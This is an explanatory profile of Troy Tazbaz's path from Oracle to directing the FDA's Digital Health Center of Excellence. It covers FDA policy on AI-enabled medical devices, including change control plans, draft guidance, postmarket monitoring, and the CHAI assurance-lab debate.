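# Troy Tazbaz: from the technology industry to the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence

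## Who is Troy Tazbaz, and what did he do before joining the FDA?

Troy Tazbaz is an American technology executive who directed the Digital Health Center of Excellence, a unit of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), from January 2023 to January 2025. He joined the FDA after about eleven years at the software company Oracle, and he has been chief strategy officer of Aligned Data Centers since 2026. Although his experience was in cloud computing and business rather than medicine or device regulation, he guided the FDA's policymaking on artificial intelligence and medical software, as MedTech Dive reported.

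### How the FDA regulates medical devices

The FDA oversees medical devices along with drugs and most foods. In US law, "device" covers bandages, pacemakers, and much software with a medical purpose, such as a program that looks for signs of a stroke in a brain scan. The FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) reviews these products. If a machine-learning model performs part of the medical function, the product is an AI-enabled device. While he was at the FDA, Tazbaz said on the podcast of Surescripts, a health information network, that the agency had allowed close to a thousand AI-enabled devices onto the market, the first in 1995.

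Most devices that need FDA review reach the market by clearance or by approval. For clearance, the maker files a premarket notification, or 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. For approval, which the law generally requires for the riskiest devices, the maker must supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Another route, De Novo, is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no equivalent on the market. A maker who later changes a device significantly may have to file a new submission with the FDA, and this rule causes most of the agency's trouble with software.

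Laws and regulations leave many questions open, such as how much testing a particular kind of software needs. The FDA answers them in guidance documents, which state its current thinking. It usually publishes a draft, collects comments from companies and the public, and issues a final version. Guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that doesn't follow it has to persuade the FDA that some other approach is good enough.

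The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which CDRH launched in 2020, develops digital health policy and shares its expertise with the rest of the agency. Tazbaz told Surescripts that the center has four teams. One writes policy and guidance. A technology team studies how companies design their products and works out ways to evaluate them, while a partnerships team works with standards organizations, patient groups and industry consortia. A clinical team examines how new tools would fit into physicians' work.

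### From network operations to Oracle

Tazbaz studied at San Diego State University, where by his own account he took computer science and then business. The university's *Deans Board of Advisors* lists a bachelor's in business administration, the field of management information systems and the year 2006. He has also said he worked continuously from age 17, so his studies probably overlapped with his first jobs.

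There is little detail about those jobs. He told Surescripts only that he worked for several start-ups and then in a variety of technical roles. The Org's *Troy Tazbaz*, a profile on a website that collects company organization charts, lists specific positions, but it gives no dates, and other biographies of him do not mention those positions. According to The Org, he worked in operations at AT&T CERFnet, an internet service provider, and as technical operations manager at Bluemountain.com, which offered electronic greeting cards. He was then a product manager at Clearwire, a wireless broadband company, and head of infrastructure operations at Ning, which let people set up their own social networks. His last post before Oracle was senior manager at Equinix, which rents out data center space. If the list is right, he spent most of these years working on the infrastructure behind internet services.

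He worked at Oracle from November 2011 to September 2022, also according to The Org. When he arrived, Oracle was a traditional seller of software and hardware that was trying to get into cloud computing. Cloud customers pay a subscription for software that Oracle runs for them over the internet, rather than buying a permanent license and running the software on their own machines. This required data centers, and planning them was an early part of his work. His title was senior director of cloud data center strategy and planning, and Fierce Healthcare's *Former Oracle exec Troy Tazbaz tapped as FDA director of digital health* credited him with establishing the global strategy for expanding Oracle's data center investments.

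That kind of planning is difficult because a company has to commit money to buildings and power before it knows how many customers will come. Oracle partly dealt with this by leasing. Its own facility in Utah took two years to build, whereas landlords who leased finished suites could add capacity in as little as six months, and by 2016 Oracle was among the largest customers of such landlords, according to Data Center Frontier's *To Compete With AWS, Oracle Will Need More Data Centers*. In February 2018, Oracle announced plans for 12 more data center regions in Asia, Europe and the Americas (Oracle, 2018). Neither account names the planners, so they don't show how much of this expansion was Tazbaz's work.

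He went on to become vice president of corporate operations, a job concerned with how Oracle had to change to sell subscriptions. Doug Kehring, the executive vice president in charge of corporate operations, and Scott Gawel, the corporate controller, described the change in a 2021 Deloitte interview, *Oracle's Business and Finance Transformations*. Oracle had to recognize revenue from subscriptions differently, and the finance department's old systems could not do that. Oracle therefore moved its own finance, personnel and supply chain departments onto the cloud products it was selling. These products changed every quarter, whereas a company running software on its own machines might upgrade once every two or three years because each upgrade was slow and expensive. Gawel admitted that many employees found all this hard to understand.

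While he was a vice president, Tazbaz discussed the same period in an interview with Jessica Ly for MarketStar's *Troy Tazbaz*. They talked about Oracle's conversion into a cloud provider, compliance with data rules, the risks of investing in data centers, and how to manage cultural change inside a company. He later told Surescripts that he had learned much of his business at Oracle, because a cloud provider has to solve the technical problem of delivering a service together with the commercial problems around it. He attributed his own part in this to some mixture of luck, timing and background.

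He ended his first period at Oracle as senior vice president of strategy and operations for the industry business unit, which developed products for particular industries. Fierce Healthcare reported that his duties included assessing regional differences within an industry, product requirements and market planning.

By his account, Tazbaz moved into health care when Oracle decided to build a business in the field and asked him to incubate it. Oracle often gave him projects that were new or going wrong. His group started with a list of well-known health policy aims, including better outcomes for patients, lower cost, greater satisfaction for medical staff and health equity, and asked whether each idea served any of them. One of the products it chose was an electronic health record, the system in which a hospital keeps its patients' data. The system proved very complex to build and slow to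 install, which he said led Oracle to buy Cerner, an established maker of such systems. Oracle then asked him to help integrate the two companies, but he saw that this would take several years and left instead.

Tazbaz knew something about health care before he joined the FDA, but only as a software supplier, and for a few years at most. Meharry Medical College's *Troy Tazbaz*, a biography from his time at the agency, describes his Oracle years as a mix of technical and business responsibilities in building and scaling the cloud business.

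### The center before he arrived

By January 2023 the Digital Health Center of Excellence had gone almost a year without a permanent director. Its first, Bakul Patel, had worked at the FDA for more than 13 years and designed much of the agency's approach to software. In February 2022 the FDA promoted him to a new post as chief digital health officer for global strategy and innovation. Al-Faruque (2022) reported in *Outgoing CDRH digital health chief* that Patel surprised many people by announcing on 30 April that he was leaving the agency. He soon joined Google. Brendan O'Leary, the deputy director, ran the center while the position was vacant.

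O'Leary had to manage a mismatch between software and the rules for changing a device. Makers of traditional devices may take years to modify them, Patel told Al-Faruque, while digital products may need updates every month or even every week. Under the ordinary rules, a significant update requires another submission and another wait. Fierce Healthcare reported criticism that the center had not kept pace with private technology, and O'Leary more or less agreed. At a conference in Boston in September 2022, he said that consumers expect their products to keep pace and that the "FDA's modifications framework is really difficult with that".

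Patel had been working on an answer since 2017. Under his precertification program, or Pre-Cert, the FDA would have evaluated the company as well as its product, and a company that met a high enough standard could have updated its software without a new 510(k) each time. The agency tested the idea in a pilot but could not go further without new powers from Congress. Patel said the agency had known this from the start. It would have needed, for instance, the power to rely on a company's own evaluation of whether a product was ready for sale and to make companies report what they learned from real-world use.

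Congress granted only part of that. In December 2022, a month before Tazbaz started, it gave the FDA express authority over predetermined change control plans, which let a maker carry out specified later changes without a new submission for each. Tazbaz therefore had a legal tool for part of the problem he inherited.

Companies had other complaints too, and the best record of them dates from shortly after he took over. The Digital Medicine Society's *Digital Health Industry Regulatory Needs Assessment* (2023) drew on three workshops with 86 people from 66 organizations, held between May and July 2023, and a follow-up survey of the participants. They found the De Novo route vague and said that developers often reduced products to their most basic features to avoid FDA regulation. They also said that review teams and divisions interpreted the same guidance differently. CDRH had by then published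 24 guidance documents with digital health content, so this problem came more from how reviewers applied guidance than from a lack of it.

The respondents were from industry and were describing their own regulator, so some of the figures mean little. Every respondent said that clearer alternative pathways to market would be valuable, but most companies would probably say the same. The complaint about inconsistent reviews is more informative because it is specific and the same people acknowledged that things had improved. They also thought US regulation of AI was ahead of Europe's.

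### The appointment

Tazbaz was about a month and a half into a planned year off when the FDA called. He told Surescripts that a chief executive in Silicon Valley had given the agency his name. He started on 30 January 2023, according to the FDA's newsletter that April (FDA, 2023).

The FDA gave general reasons for choosing Tazbaz, citing his leadership and management experience in the technology industry. It said he would lead the center in its "third phase", which meant more partnerships with outside organizations, new regulatory frameworks for digital health, and closer alignment with regulators in other countries. FDA spokesperson Jim McKinney told Fierce Healthcare much the same. In the trade press, Citeline's *Former Oracle Exec Joins FDA As Director Of Digital Health Center* introduced him as a cloud expert who would bring business experience to the role.

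The directorship was not new when Tazbaz took it. GovCIO Media's *FDA Advances Digital Health Innovation With New Effort* had introduced Patel as the center's first director, and Tazbaz has called himself the second. Al-Faruque (2023), in *This Week at FDA*, described him as taking over from O'Leary. But Life Science Partner (2023), the firm that announced his recruitment, called the job a new role. It gave him two titles, division director for digital health and director of the center, so it may have meant that the combination was new, but it didn't explain.

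Tazbaz recalls telling the FDA on a call that he had no medical background and was not a researcher, a lawyer or a specialist in regulatory affairs, "nothing like what you traditionally hire". As he remembers it, the agency replied that it already had all of those people but lacked someone who knew how the industry thinks and could help it decide how to deal with companies. He accepted because AI and other new technologies were moving quickly, and he thought his technical knowledge and business sense could help work out how to enable the industry while keeping safeguards in place.

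The comparison is partly right, because Tazbaz had worked for years at a company that was replacing rare, heavy upgrades with frequent small ones, and device reviewers were struggling with a similar change. But the risks are different. A faulty update to accounting software can disrupt a customer's work for a week, whereas a faulty update to a diagnostic program can lead a doctor to miss a disease. Nothing in his career had required him to judge clinical evidence or to decide how much of it a device should need.

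A director who thinks like people in industry may also come to see the agency's job as they do. Tazbaz wrote in the Digital Medicine Society's assessment that regulations should be "compatible with the business pressures" on developers. In October 2023 he told a medical technology conference that the FDA's dealings with industry could not be a "transactional relationship", according to RAPS's *FDA launches Digital Health Advisory Committee to address cross-cutting issues* (2023). The FDA had hired him to build such ties, so these remarks are not evidence that he neglected safety, but they do show how much he would depend on colleagues for the medical and legal work. The center was advertising for a physician and a regulatory lawyer in the same newsletter that welcomed him.

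## What AI policies did the FDA issue while he led digital health?

In Tazbaz's two years as director, the FDA wrote a policy on updating AI-enabled devices, created an advisory committee on digital health, and drafted broad recommendations for makers of AI-enabled devices. Work on the update policy began years before he arrived. The recommendations were still a draft in October 2026.

The update policy deals with the problem O'Leary described in 2022. A machine-learning model learns from examples, so its maker can often improve it by retraining it on more of them. But retraining can make a model worse, sometimes only for certain patients. Each significant change normally needs a new submission, so a company releasing a retrained model every three months might have to file four times a year.

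A predetermined change control plan lets a company that is applying to sell a device also ask for permission to make planned changes to it later. The FDA told companies in a slide presentation that these plans are optional.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

The FDA set out three parts of a plan in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

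In the first part, the company lists each specific change it plans and the performance it expects afterward. Its engineers can make the changes by hand, or the software can change itself, which the FDA calls continuous learning.

The second part is the modification protocol, which describes how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The company has to set the pass marks for the tests in advance. The FDA also wants it to keep its test data separate from the data used to build the model, and generally to get the test data from different sites. Otherwise a model could do well on the tests by learning the quirks of one hospital's equipment and then fail elsewhere.

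The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of the changes and how the tests will control the risks. For example, a model that catches more cases of a disease may also raise more false alarms.

A company with an authorized plan checks every proposed update against it. If the plan's description includes the change and the company has followed the protocol, it can release the update and record what it did. If the description doesn't include the change, the ordinary rules apply. If the description includes the change but the company didn't follow the protocol, it will probably need a new submission. A company that departs from its plan and sells the device anyway may be breaking the law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

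To keep doctors and patients informed, the FDA also recommends that the company state on the label that the device has an authorized plan, and later add what it changed, what data it used and how well the device now performs.

### An invented example

Suppose a company sells a program that analyzes chest X-rays and moves those with a possible collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's list. This example and its numbers are invented.

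The authorized version has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90 of every 100 X-rays that do show a collapsed lung. Its specificity is 88%, so it correctly leaves alone 88 of every 100 that don't. In its plan, the company says it will retrain the model on new X-rays from the same types of machine, for the same purpose. It will test each new version on 2,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data: 400 with a collapsed lung and 1,600 without. It will release a version only if:

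- sensitivity is at least 90%;
- specificity is at least 88%;
- sensitivity is at least 87% in each listed group of patients, such as women and people over 65.

The first retrained version finds 372 of the 400 collapsed lungs and raises 176 false alarms. Its sensitivity is 93% overall and 88% in the worst-performing group, and its specificity is 89%. It meets all three limits, so the company can release it without a new submission.

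The second version misses even fewer collapsed lungs, finding 380 of the 400, but it raises 256 false alarms and its specificity falls to 84%, so the plan doesn't permit the update. Some hospitals might gladly accept that trade-off, but the company can't make that decision under its plan. It can keep the existing version, which doesn't count as a departure from the plan, or ask the FDA to authorize the new one.

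If the company also taught the program to flag broken ribs, that change would fall outside the plan however well the program performed, because the description covers only collapsed lungs.

A company that tries 20 retrained versions on the same 2,000 X-rays may eventually get one that meets the numerical limits by luck. The protocol therefore has to set rules for how the company uses its test data, as well as the score a version must reach.

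### Where the policy came from

The FDA proposed these plans in a discussion paper in April 2019, almost four years before Tazbaz joined. It asked the public 18 questions about the proposal and then held meetings on AI in medical imaging, patients' trust in AI-enabled devices and what companies should tell users.

In January 2021 the Digital Health Center of Excellence, then under Patel, issued an action plan for software that uses AI. One of the center's main commitments was to develop the 2019 proposal further. It also promised work on transparency, bias and performance in everyday use, subjects that the draft guidance of January 2025 addressed again.

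Congress provided the legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, codified in the U.S. Code as *§ 360e–4*, a device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product onto the market by promising to fix it later. The FDA may also require companies to report when a device does not work as intended under the plan.

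Another provision keeps standards from gradually drifting. A company that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an older one that has changed under a plan must use the version of the older device that the FDA originally authorized. Without this rule, each new device could be cleared by comparison with one whose changes the FDA had never reviewed in their finished form.

Congress said little about which changes a plan may include. According to FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* (2024), the statute gives the FDA wide latitude on this, which left much for the agency to settle in guidance. Section 515C isn't limited to software, and in 2024 the FDA also drafted a policy on such plans for all types of devices.

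The FDA released the draft for AI-enabled devices on 3 April 2023, nine weeks after Tazbaz started. He can't have had much to do with its basic design. The FDA described it as the next step in the framework from the 2021 action plan, and its docket number dates from 2022, so the agency had probably opened the docket before he arrived.

He had more time to influence the final version, which the FDA issued on 4 December 2024, but it is much like the draft. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the permitted kinds of modification and the required parts of a plan had hardly changed. She thought the most noteworthy difference was the new title, since the policy now covered AI in general and the draft had been about machine learning. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) also called the final version largely consistent with the draft.

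In response to comments on the draft, the FDA said in its Federal Register notice that it had clarified the policy's scope, what companies should tell users, and the difference between training, tuning and test data. It also added recommendations on monitoring devices after they are sold. The notice lists Sonja Fulmer as the contact at CDRH and does not mention Tazbaz. The FDA issues guidance as an institution and seldom credits individuals, so the omission is weak evidence about his role. The guidance lists the Digital Health Center of Excellence as the contact for device companies' questions, so his unit was responsible for at least part of the work.

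The agency's priorities are a better hint of his influence. Each year CDRH publishes an A-list of the guidance it most wants to complete and a B-list of guidance it will issue if resources allow. For fiscal 2023 it gave guidance on AI-enabled devices a low priority, and Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who follows the field, was "heartbroken", according to Citeline's *What A Difference A Year Makes; AI Makes The A-List*. For fiscal 2024, the first list after Tazbaz's arrival, the subject moved to the A-list. He may have pushed for this, but Congress had just passed section 515C and public interest in AI was growing fast, so CDRH might well have done the same under another director.

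Sara Gerke and colleagues raised a more basic objection to the framework in a 2020 article, which the FDA cites in the final guidance. They argued that regulators need to look beyond the product to the whole system in which people use it. The same program can help in one hospital and do harm in another if the staff there trust it too much or have no time to check its results. The FDA's labeling advice addresses a small part of this concern, because it is meant to help users understand what has changed. But a predetermined change control plan still focuses on the product, and tests on stored X-rays can't show how busy radiologists will respond to an update.

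The policy remained in place after Tazbaz left the agency. The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025. Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) gives that as the date of the final version, but the December 2024 document was already final. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) still recommends the same three parts.

The version for all device types has moved more slowly. The FDA put this guidance, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, on its A-list for fiscal 2026 but still described it as a draft in May 2026. Regulators in other countries have also taken up the idea. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which they coordinate their rules, has finalized principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

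### The Digital Health Advisory Committee

In October 2023 the FDA created a committee of outside experts to advise it on questions across digital health, such as AI, virtual reality, wearable devices and monitoring patients at home. Jeff Shuren, the director of CDRH and Tazbaz's superior, announced the committee at a medical technology conference. He said that CDRH was setting it up for the whole agency and that existing committees would continue to advise on individual products. RAPS reported that the committee would have nine voting members, with temporary members joining for particular topics.

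Tazbaz spoke at the same event and presented the committee as part of a wider effort to listen to and work with industry. Doug Kelly, CDRH's deputy director for science, went further and said the agency was "95% aligned with what everybody else wants". This is an odd way to introduce a committee whose value depends on its independence, though the audience was full of device companies and Kelly may have been trying to be polite.

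The committee also heard from people outside industry. At its first meeting, in November 2024, the FDA took advice from patients, physicians and researchers on generative AI devices, according to MedTech Dive. The agency asked how it should evaluate the devices before sale, manage their risks and monitor them afterward.

The FDA's usual questions are harder to answer for generative AI, which produces new text or images. The X-ray program above gives one of two answers, so its maker can count the mistakes. A program that writes a full report on the X-ray can be wrong in many ways, including some that no tester thought of. Patients may also ask a chatbot questions far outside its intended purpose.

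The committee could have had only a limited effect on the draft guidance of January 2025, although MedTech Dive wrote that the comments from this period "culminated" in it. The FDA published the 67-page draft less than seven weeks after the meeting, and three of its centers issued it together, so most of the text must have existed already.

The Digital Health Center of Excellence, by then under Rick Abramson, led an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). In it, CDRH proposes judging risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper as a comprehensive effort to find out whether the existing approaches are sufficient. The FDA was asking the public some of the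 same questions it had put to the committee almost two years before.

### The January 2025 draft guidance

On 6 January 2025, in Tazbaz's last month at the agency, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general, not only on updates to them. According to the FDA's announcement, the draft contains advice on designing, developing and maintaining such a device and on what to put in the submission.

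A submission should describe the device, show how the company tested its performance, and include a plan for managing risks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* that the FDA also wants to know about the user interface and how the company handled its data.

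Transparency is one of three recurring concerns in the advice. Companies should explain in plain terms what the AI does, its limits and how to use it, because a doctor who doesn't know a program's weak points can't tell when to overrule it.

Another is bias. A model that learned mostly from one group of patients may do worse with others, and a good average score can hide this. For example, a hypothetical program that finds 95% of cases in a group making up 90% of the test patients, but only 60% in everyone else, would still find 91.5% of cases overall if the disease were equally common in both groups. The draft includes strategies for reducing such differences.

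The third concern is how a model performs after sale. It can get worse even if nobody changes it, for instance because a hospital buys new scanners or begins to treat a different mix of patients. The FDA therefore explains when it thinks a company should monitor performance in use. This is part of the total product lifecycle approach, which Tazbaz had publicly called for in October 2024. The FDA had already relied on that approach in the 2019 discussion paper.

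His role in this draft is clearer than his role in the earlier one. He had been director for almost two years when it came out, and he spoke for the agency in its press announcement, describing the draft as bringing together the relevant information for developers. He was therefore publicly responsible for it as head of the center, but this doesn't show which parts he shaped.

Two major trade associations for device makers objected that the draft at least partly repeated existing guidance, according to McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*. Repetition can be useful when advice is scattered over many documents, and companies had told the Digital Medicine Society that reviewers interpreted the same guidance differently. But if the FDA restates a rule in slightly different words, its reviewers may disagree more about what the rule means.

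The FDA had received 48 submissions by the time the comment period closed in April 2025. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reported that some commenters thought the guidance should apply only to advanced types of AI. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA had defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Read literally, this could include fairly simple programs that raise few of the problems the draft addresses, so the commenters had a point.

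The FDA usually answers such criticism when it finalizes a document, and it hadn't finalized this one by October 2026. The change of administration in January 2025 made the draft's future uncertain, and Greenberg Traurig warned early on that the FDA might revise it in light of President Trump's executive order on AI. The center also lost staff that year. The agency put the final version on the B-list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, and in July 2026 it still marked *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) as a draft not for implementation.

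The FDA still aims to publish the final version by the end of September 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. On 1 October 2026 it listed both among its top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

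## What did he argue about overseeing medical AI, and why did he leave CHAI's board?

Tazbaz argued that AI-enabled devices need oversight throughout their working life, not only before sale, because a model's performance depends on where and how people use it. He wanted developers and hospitals to do much of this oversight. He made this case in two FDA blog posts in 2024, in the Surescripts interview, in talks and in the medical journal *JAMA*. As part of this effort, he joined the board of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a private nonprofit that develops standards for AI in health care, and left four months later.

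### Oversight after the sale

An algorithm trained on data from patients in Boston may not work on patients in Santa Fe, as Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) pointed out. An FDA reviewer can see how a program did in its tests but can't know how it will do in every hospital that buys it.

In *The Promise Artificial Intelligence Holds for Improving Health Care*, Tazbaz called for continuous monitoring before, during and after deployment, to catch bad data before a model's performance became unsatisfactory. He also wanted the health sector to agree on standards for developing AI and to explain to users how developers had trained each model. He wrote that quality assurance should be "right-sized" for institutions of all sizes, but he didn't say who would pay for it.

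In July 2024 he published a more detailed post, *A Lifecycle Management Approach toward Delivering Safe, Effective AI-enabled Health Care*, with John Nicol, a digital health specialist at his center. They borrowed an idea from software engineering, where teams have long managed a program from planning to retirement. MedTech Dive reported that their diagram is a wheel with seven stages. It runs from planning and design through model building to evaluation in real use, and then back to planning.

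Each stage has a list of things to consider. Under "data suitability", for example, a developer could look for standards and measures of data quality, where the data came from and how well they cover the population. People can use the diagram to find gaps in existing standards, but it doesn't set pass marks. Tazbaz told Surescripts that the FDA had meant it as a starting point and that "we need the industry to own that", because the agency isn't a standards organization. But companies writing their own standard have little reason to make it strict.

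He was optimistic about the technology itself. AI needs good data, so he hoped it would force hospitals and software companies to fix their long-standing trouble with exchanging records. The US is short of medical staff and many are burned out, so he also thought talk of AI replacing doctors was misplaced. He wanted AI to take over some of the staff's administrative work.

### Large language models

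Tazbaz worried most about generative AI, including large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. By October 2024, no company had applied to the FDA to sell a device that used it. He called generative AI "a completely different type of product" at a town hall in Toronto, which Citeline's *Passing The Torch* dates to 17 October. According to MedTech Dive, he said the FDA had to think about oversight after sale, "given the fact that it adapts".

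Tazbaz told Surescripts that a predictive model, such as one that estimates disease risk, largely stays the same until a person changes it, so monitoring it is fairly straightforward. But a generative model, he said, may answer the same question differently each time, and several of the answers may be right, which makes it hard to tell when the model has started to go wrong.

"Adapts" conflates changes in a language model's output with changes in the model itself. The output can vary without the model having learned anything, because the software chooses partly at random among likely words and each conversation gives it different text to work from. The model usually stays the same until its developer replaces it. But developers replace models often, and a device maker may rely on another company's model that it doesn't control, so there is still good reason to keep checking.

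Aldo Badano, who leads the FDA division that studies imaging and software reliability, described the available checks to the agency's advisory committee that November. He used the example of a program that writes reports on medical images. An automatic score based on how similar the wording is may miss the difference between "left" and "right", or between "fusion" and "effusion", which is a buildup of fluid. An expert would catch such errors, but experts are expensive and don't always agree. A second AI model could check reports in bulk, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. Badano's laboratories were testing a checker of this type that uses a series of yes-or-no questions, according to the FDA transcript.

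Tazbaz set out his views most fully in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a paper he wrote with Haider Warraich, an FDA colleague, and Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner. It appeared online in October 2024 and in print in January 2025. Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf warned that even a program that only summarizes a doctor's notes can invent things or add a diagnosis that nobody discussed. MedTech Dive reported that they didn't want to leave all the checking to clinicians and preferred tools that assess language models in the settings where people use them. This makes sense, since a doctor who has to verify every line of a summary saves little time by using it.

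The FDA has since moved somewhat in this direction. In its August 2026 discussion paper, it said it was considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterward. It had still not authorized any device that uses generative AI, according to MedTech Dive, although it had authorized more than 1,500 other AI-enabled devices.

### Can hospitals do the monitoring?

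Tazbaz and his co-authors admitted that neither developers nor clinicians were "fully equipped for the recurrent, local assessment of AI" that they proposed. The effort might also exceed any current regulatory scheme, and the FDA might need new powers from Congress. PYMNTS's *FDA Calls for Monitoring of AI as Tech Uses Widen in Healthcare* reported that they compared the attention AI needs to the monitoring of patients in intensive care.

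Califf was blunter at the November 2024 committee meeting, saying he had "looked far and wide" and didn't believe a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. He also said clinicians around the country were telling him that hospitals chose AI almost purely on financial grounds. If so, hospitals will check a program's savings long before its effect on patients.

Monitoring is expensive even for rich hospitals. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, recalled a conversation with one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. This is one anecdote about an unnamed hospital, from a man whose organization promotes AI oversight, but the American Hospital Association has publicly made a similar complaint. It told the FDA that monitoring shouldn't be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive"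 and that hospitals differ widely in what they can afford, according to 24x7.

Besides the obstacle of money, a small hospital may have too few cases to notice that a program is getting worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital sees 20 collapsed lungs a year and uses a program that should find 90% of them. In an average year the program would miss two, or four if it deteriorated and found only 80%. But a program that hadn't deteriorated would still miss four or more in about 13% of years by chance, so the hospital couldn't tell from one year's results whether anything was wrong.

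If twenty such hospitals pooled their results, they would have 400 cases, and a decline at every hospital would raise the expected misses from 40 to 80, too large a rise to mistake for chance. If the program had deteriorated at only one hospital, the expected total would rise to 42 and nobody would notice. Pooling is therefore poorly suited to detecting the local failures that worried Tazbaz and Califf, though it works well for problems that every hospital shares.

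People disagree about who should be responsible. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive in 2026 that sellers should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience this was "not always happening". She thought hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. It seems reasonable for sellers to pay for most of the monitoring, because they can spread the cost over many customers, but they would still need hospitals to tell them what happened to patients.

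### The assurance laboratories

One proposed solution was a network of assurance laboratories, independent bodies that would test health AI models for developers and hospitals. Tazbaz and eight coauthors made the proposal in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024), which *JAMA* published online in December 2023 and in print in January 2024. His coauthors included Anderson and Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department.

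Tazbaz and his coauthors argued that guidance on evaluating AI already existed but that the country had no public, nationwide way of applying it. They proposed that a partnership between government and private organizations set up laboratories to test models and write reports on their performance. Hospitals could share these reports and use them to manage a model over time and across different groups of patients.

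The proposal also listed alternatives, including laboratories run by the government, companies or individual hospitals, and suggested starting with a few laboratories that tried different approaches, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance*. John Halamka, a co-author and the president of Mayo Clinic Platform, saw problems with most of these options. In Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, he and Paul Cerrato wrote that small hospitals couldn't afford their own laboratories, that laboratories run by large AI developers would raise ethical concerns, and that a national network could approve algorithms that didn't suit the way local doctors work.

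The laboratories might also have gone unchecked. Tazbaz said in an interview that the FDA had no authority to regulate them, according to Medtech Insight's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*. A laboratory that depended on fees from developers would have had a reason to keep them happy, and the FDA could not have stepped in.

### Joining and leaving CHAI's board

CHAI, which hospitals, universities and technology companies had formed in 2021, made the laboratories its main project. In March 2024 it became a nonprofit and named Anderson its first chief executive and Halamka chair of its board (CHAI, 2024). Tazbaz and Tripathi joined the board as federal liaisons, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Coalition for Health AI Names CEO, Directors, Advisory Boards*, and had no vote.

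Califf said at the launch that AI oversight was "too large to be contained within the FDA" and that the agency would look to CHAI for an approach to regulating generative AI, Fierce Healthcare reported. The FDA later described its work with CHAI as routine, since the agency belongs to many industry groups, but Califf's speech had suggested a closer relationship.

Critics feared that large companies would shape the rules for their smaller competitors. On 18 June 2024, Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA to ask what part it would play in the laboratories and how their work would differ from its own approval of devices. They supported CHAI's aims but cautioned against "outsourcing" the agency's role to an organization that didn't give small businesses a place in its governance. The venture capital firm a16z also thought companies such as Google and Microsoft, together with Mayo Clinic, could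 use CHAI to control which AI products reached the market.

Michael Pencina, a co-founder and board member, replied that large technology companies had only one of the board's seven votes and that CHAI had hundreds of start-ups as members. That answers part of the criticism, but a16z was also worried about established hospital systems, and the president of a Mayo Clinic business chaired the board.

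Tazbaz and Tripathi were both gone by early July. Anderson announced their departure on LinkedIn in a post that Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal officials withdrawal from health AI coalition* dates to 4 July, 16 days after the lawmakers' letter. The explanations differ:

| Who gave the reason | What they said |
|---|---|
| Tripathi | His new roles as HHS's chief AI officer and co-chair of its AI task force could create conflicts of interest. |
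| FDA | It no longer needed to engage with CHAI "at that level". |
| CHAI | Both men resigned to avoid potential conflicts with HHS's work on AI. |

Tripathi's reason is specific and plausible, and he added that leaving was no reflection on CHAI. CHAI gave much the same reason for both men in a summary of one of its meetings, but the FDA didn't mention a conflict when it explained Tazbaz's departure. The FDA said it had worked with CHAI because of the group's role in developing standards and best practices. But that work was still going on, and at the meeting where CHAI announced the resignations, it also planned to have members test its checklist of assurance standards. The FDA's statement therefore doesn't really explain why the agency no longer needed a board seat.

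The lawmakers' letter may have prompted the resignations. MedTech Dive noted that they came shortly after it, and in late June the FDA had still been defending such partnerships. But none of the three explanations mentions the letter, and the reports don't quote Tazbaz on his reasons. The FDA described the withdrawal as the agency's decision, so leaving may not have been his choice.

He doesn't seem to have changed his mind about working with industry. According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), he told the advisory committee in November that partnerships between government and private organizations had solved hard problems throughout US history, and that generative AI was an opportunity for another such partnership. CHAI said the FDA continued to give it feedback.

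### The laboratories fail and the dispute grows

Anderson had expected about 30 laboratories to open during 2024, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. That October, around 80 people from CHAI's member organizations met in Las Vegas, still asking who the customers would be, who would pay and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Anderson was telling reporters at the time that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

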